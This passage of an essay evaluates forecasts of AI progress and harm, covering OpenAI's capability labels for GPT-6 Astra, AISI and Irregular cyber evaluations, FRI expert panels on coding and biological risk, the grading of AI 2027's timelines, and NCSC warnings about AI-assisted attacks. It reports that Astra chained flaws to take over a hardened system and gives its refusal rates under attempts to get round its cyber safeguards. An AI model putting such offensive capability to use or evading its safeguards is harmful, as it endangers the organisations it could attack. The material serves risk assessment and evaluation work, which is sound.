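As the developer, OpenAI had advantages over outside forecasters. It knew what it was training, and it also decides which label each model gets, so it was judging its own forecasts. The phrases "may reach" and "cannot rule out" don't state probabilities, so warnings that use them are hard to prove wrong. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the February model as High, as it had done with ChatGPT agent.

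The Critical designation has more outside support. Constantin reports that AISI considers its Zero Energy results consistent with OpenAI's rating of both Astra models. In OpenAI's own tests, according to SecurityWeek, Astra found two previously unknown vulnerabilities by itself and combined several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, found that the success rate on its Hard challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with Astra, but neither model solved any of the Elite challenges.

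Outsiders can't tell from the labels whether OpenAI updated too slowly. Developers' best models rarely lose abilities, so a series of labels will normally rise even if the forecasts behind them are excellent. To apply the revision test, outsiders would need the probability OpenAI assigned in February to reaching Critical by September, and OpenAI didn't publish it.

About seven months passed between the first High designation and the first Critical one, and the earlier formula can be applied to that interval. If High serves as the warning for Critical, assessments come every 180 days, and safeguards take 90 days to prepare, the chance of having the safeguards ready in time is about two in three. One interval is a weak basis for predicting the next, especially since the February designation was precautionary.

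### What expert panels predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests. Its panel's median forecast for one coding benchmark was 14%, but a model scored 33%, more than twice as high. Good median forecasts are too low half the time, so a higher score isn't a forecasting failure in itself. But an assessor who had planned around 14% would have been unprepared for a score this far above it.

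In FRI's 2025 study of biological risk, experts forecast both AI performance on a test and the risk of a deadly epidemic. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. The median expert didn't expect AI to reach that level before 2030. Tests by FRI and SecureBio suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it in April 2025.

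On those results, the forecast date for the test score was more than four and a half years too late. The forecast of harm could still be right, too high or too low, and a few more years of waiting won't show which. A year without such an epidemic is almost as likely if the yearly risk is 1.5% as if it is 0.3%. It would take about 190 years without one to raise the odds in favor of the lower figure tenfold.

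Experts have also overestimated how much AI would help beginners with laboratory work. Before the trial with 153 novices, they predicted that far more people with AI would finish the core tasks than the 5.2% who did. The FRI forecasts had instead underestimated how well models would do on written tasks. An assessor shouldn't correct for that error by raising every biological forecast, because doing so would have made the prediction for the trial worse.

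### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems automating coding, then AI research, and reaching superintelligence during 2027. It contains many predictions specific enough to grade.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, compared its figures for 2025 with what happened. They calculated how fast each measure had moved relative to the scenario and put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, changes that the scenario expected in 12 months would take about 18. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised the overall estimate to about 75%, which would mean 16 months for the same changes.

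Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate progress at 58% to 66% of their scenario's pace when they group the predictions by category. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They consider the higher figures less reliable, although those figures would make their scenario look better. At 65% of the pace, the scenario's rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before allowing for other factors that might slow it down or speed it up.

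*AI 2027* therefore overestimated how fast AI would progress in its first year, while FRI's panel underestimated progress on the coding benchmark. The errors went in opposite directions because *AI 2027* predicted much faster progress than the panel did. The error in a forecast depends as much on the forecaster's initial expectations as on how quickly AI improved.

The AI Futures Project has also revised its dates in both directions. According to 一色, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the new model it published in December 2025 delayed its projections by about four years. The representative dates became May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. Eight months later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become slightly shorter.

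Revisions in both directions don't suggest slow updating. But a four-year shift that comes partly from a new forecasting model shows how much the dates depend on assumptions that no test has settled. Lifland and colleagues say their original method, based on METR's time horizons, has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and people disagree about whether growth in the horizon should speed up. The project now also uses AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up software engineers.

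Users of the forecasting site Metaculus have also moved their expected date for "weakly general AI" later. This is weaker evidence of error than it seems, because a forecast date should usually move later while the event hasn't happened. If an event has a constant 25% chance of happening each year, a forecaster should give it an even chance of happening within about 2.4 years. After a year without the event, the forecaster should still say 2.4 years, so the projected date moves a year later even though the original forecast was correct. If the date moved by more than a year per year, that would show that users had come to expect slower progress.

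Simple extrapolation of general ability has the steadiest record. Extending the trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index from late 2024 would have predicted the best score of September 2026 quite well, but it would have given little indication that Zero Energy would fall that year.

### Forecasts of harm

Knowing that a dangerous capability has arrived isn't enough to forecast whether attacks will become more common, because harm also depends on who has access to the model, how well its safeguards work and how people defend themselves. With safeguards off, Astra is a more capable attacker than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol.

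Official warnings about harm are mostly too vague to score. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI models could outsmart current cybersecurity know-how within months, according to CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years*. Six months later, Zero Energy gives the warning some support. But Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves. He didn't specify the share or a date, so his forecast can't be scored.

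The Jakarta Post mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget reports that some online services of the Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after one of these attacks. The incidents show that the concern is practical, but they can't be matched to a published probability, and it's unclear from them how much of the damage skilled attackers could have done without AI.

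Warnings can also prevent the harm they describe. The NCSC told organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and to take old systems offline if they can't be patched or monitored. If enough organisations comply and few attacks succeed in 2027, the warning will look exaggerated even if it was accurate when issued. A forecaster can reduce this problem by giving one probability for if people act on the warning and another for if they don't, much as FRI asked about biological risk with and without stronger safeguards.

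One of the NCSC's forecasts is specific enough to check. Haigh expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, to gain cyber abilities comparable to GPT-6 Astra's during 2027. Help Net Security quotes him as basing this on open-weight models lagging the leading models by four to six months. In July, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Astra was released in September, so a lag of four to seven months would end between January and April 2027.

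AISI could test this forecast by running new open-weight models on the Zero Energy range. It plans to strengthen the isolation between the outer and inner parts of the network in the next version, which will make the range a better test of a full attack. It should also keep a copy of the original version, including the router fault. Otherwise, if an open-weight model fails in 2027, it will be unclear whether the forecast was wrong or the test had become harder.
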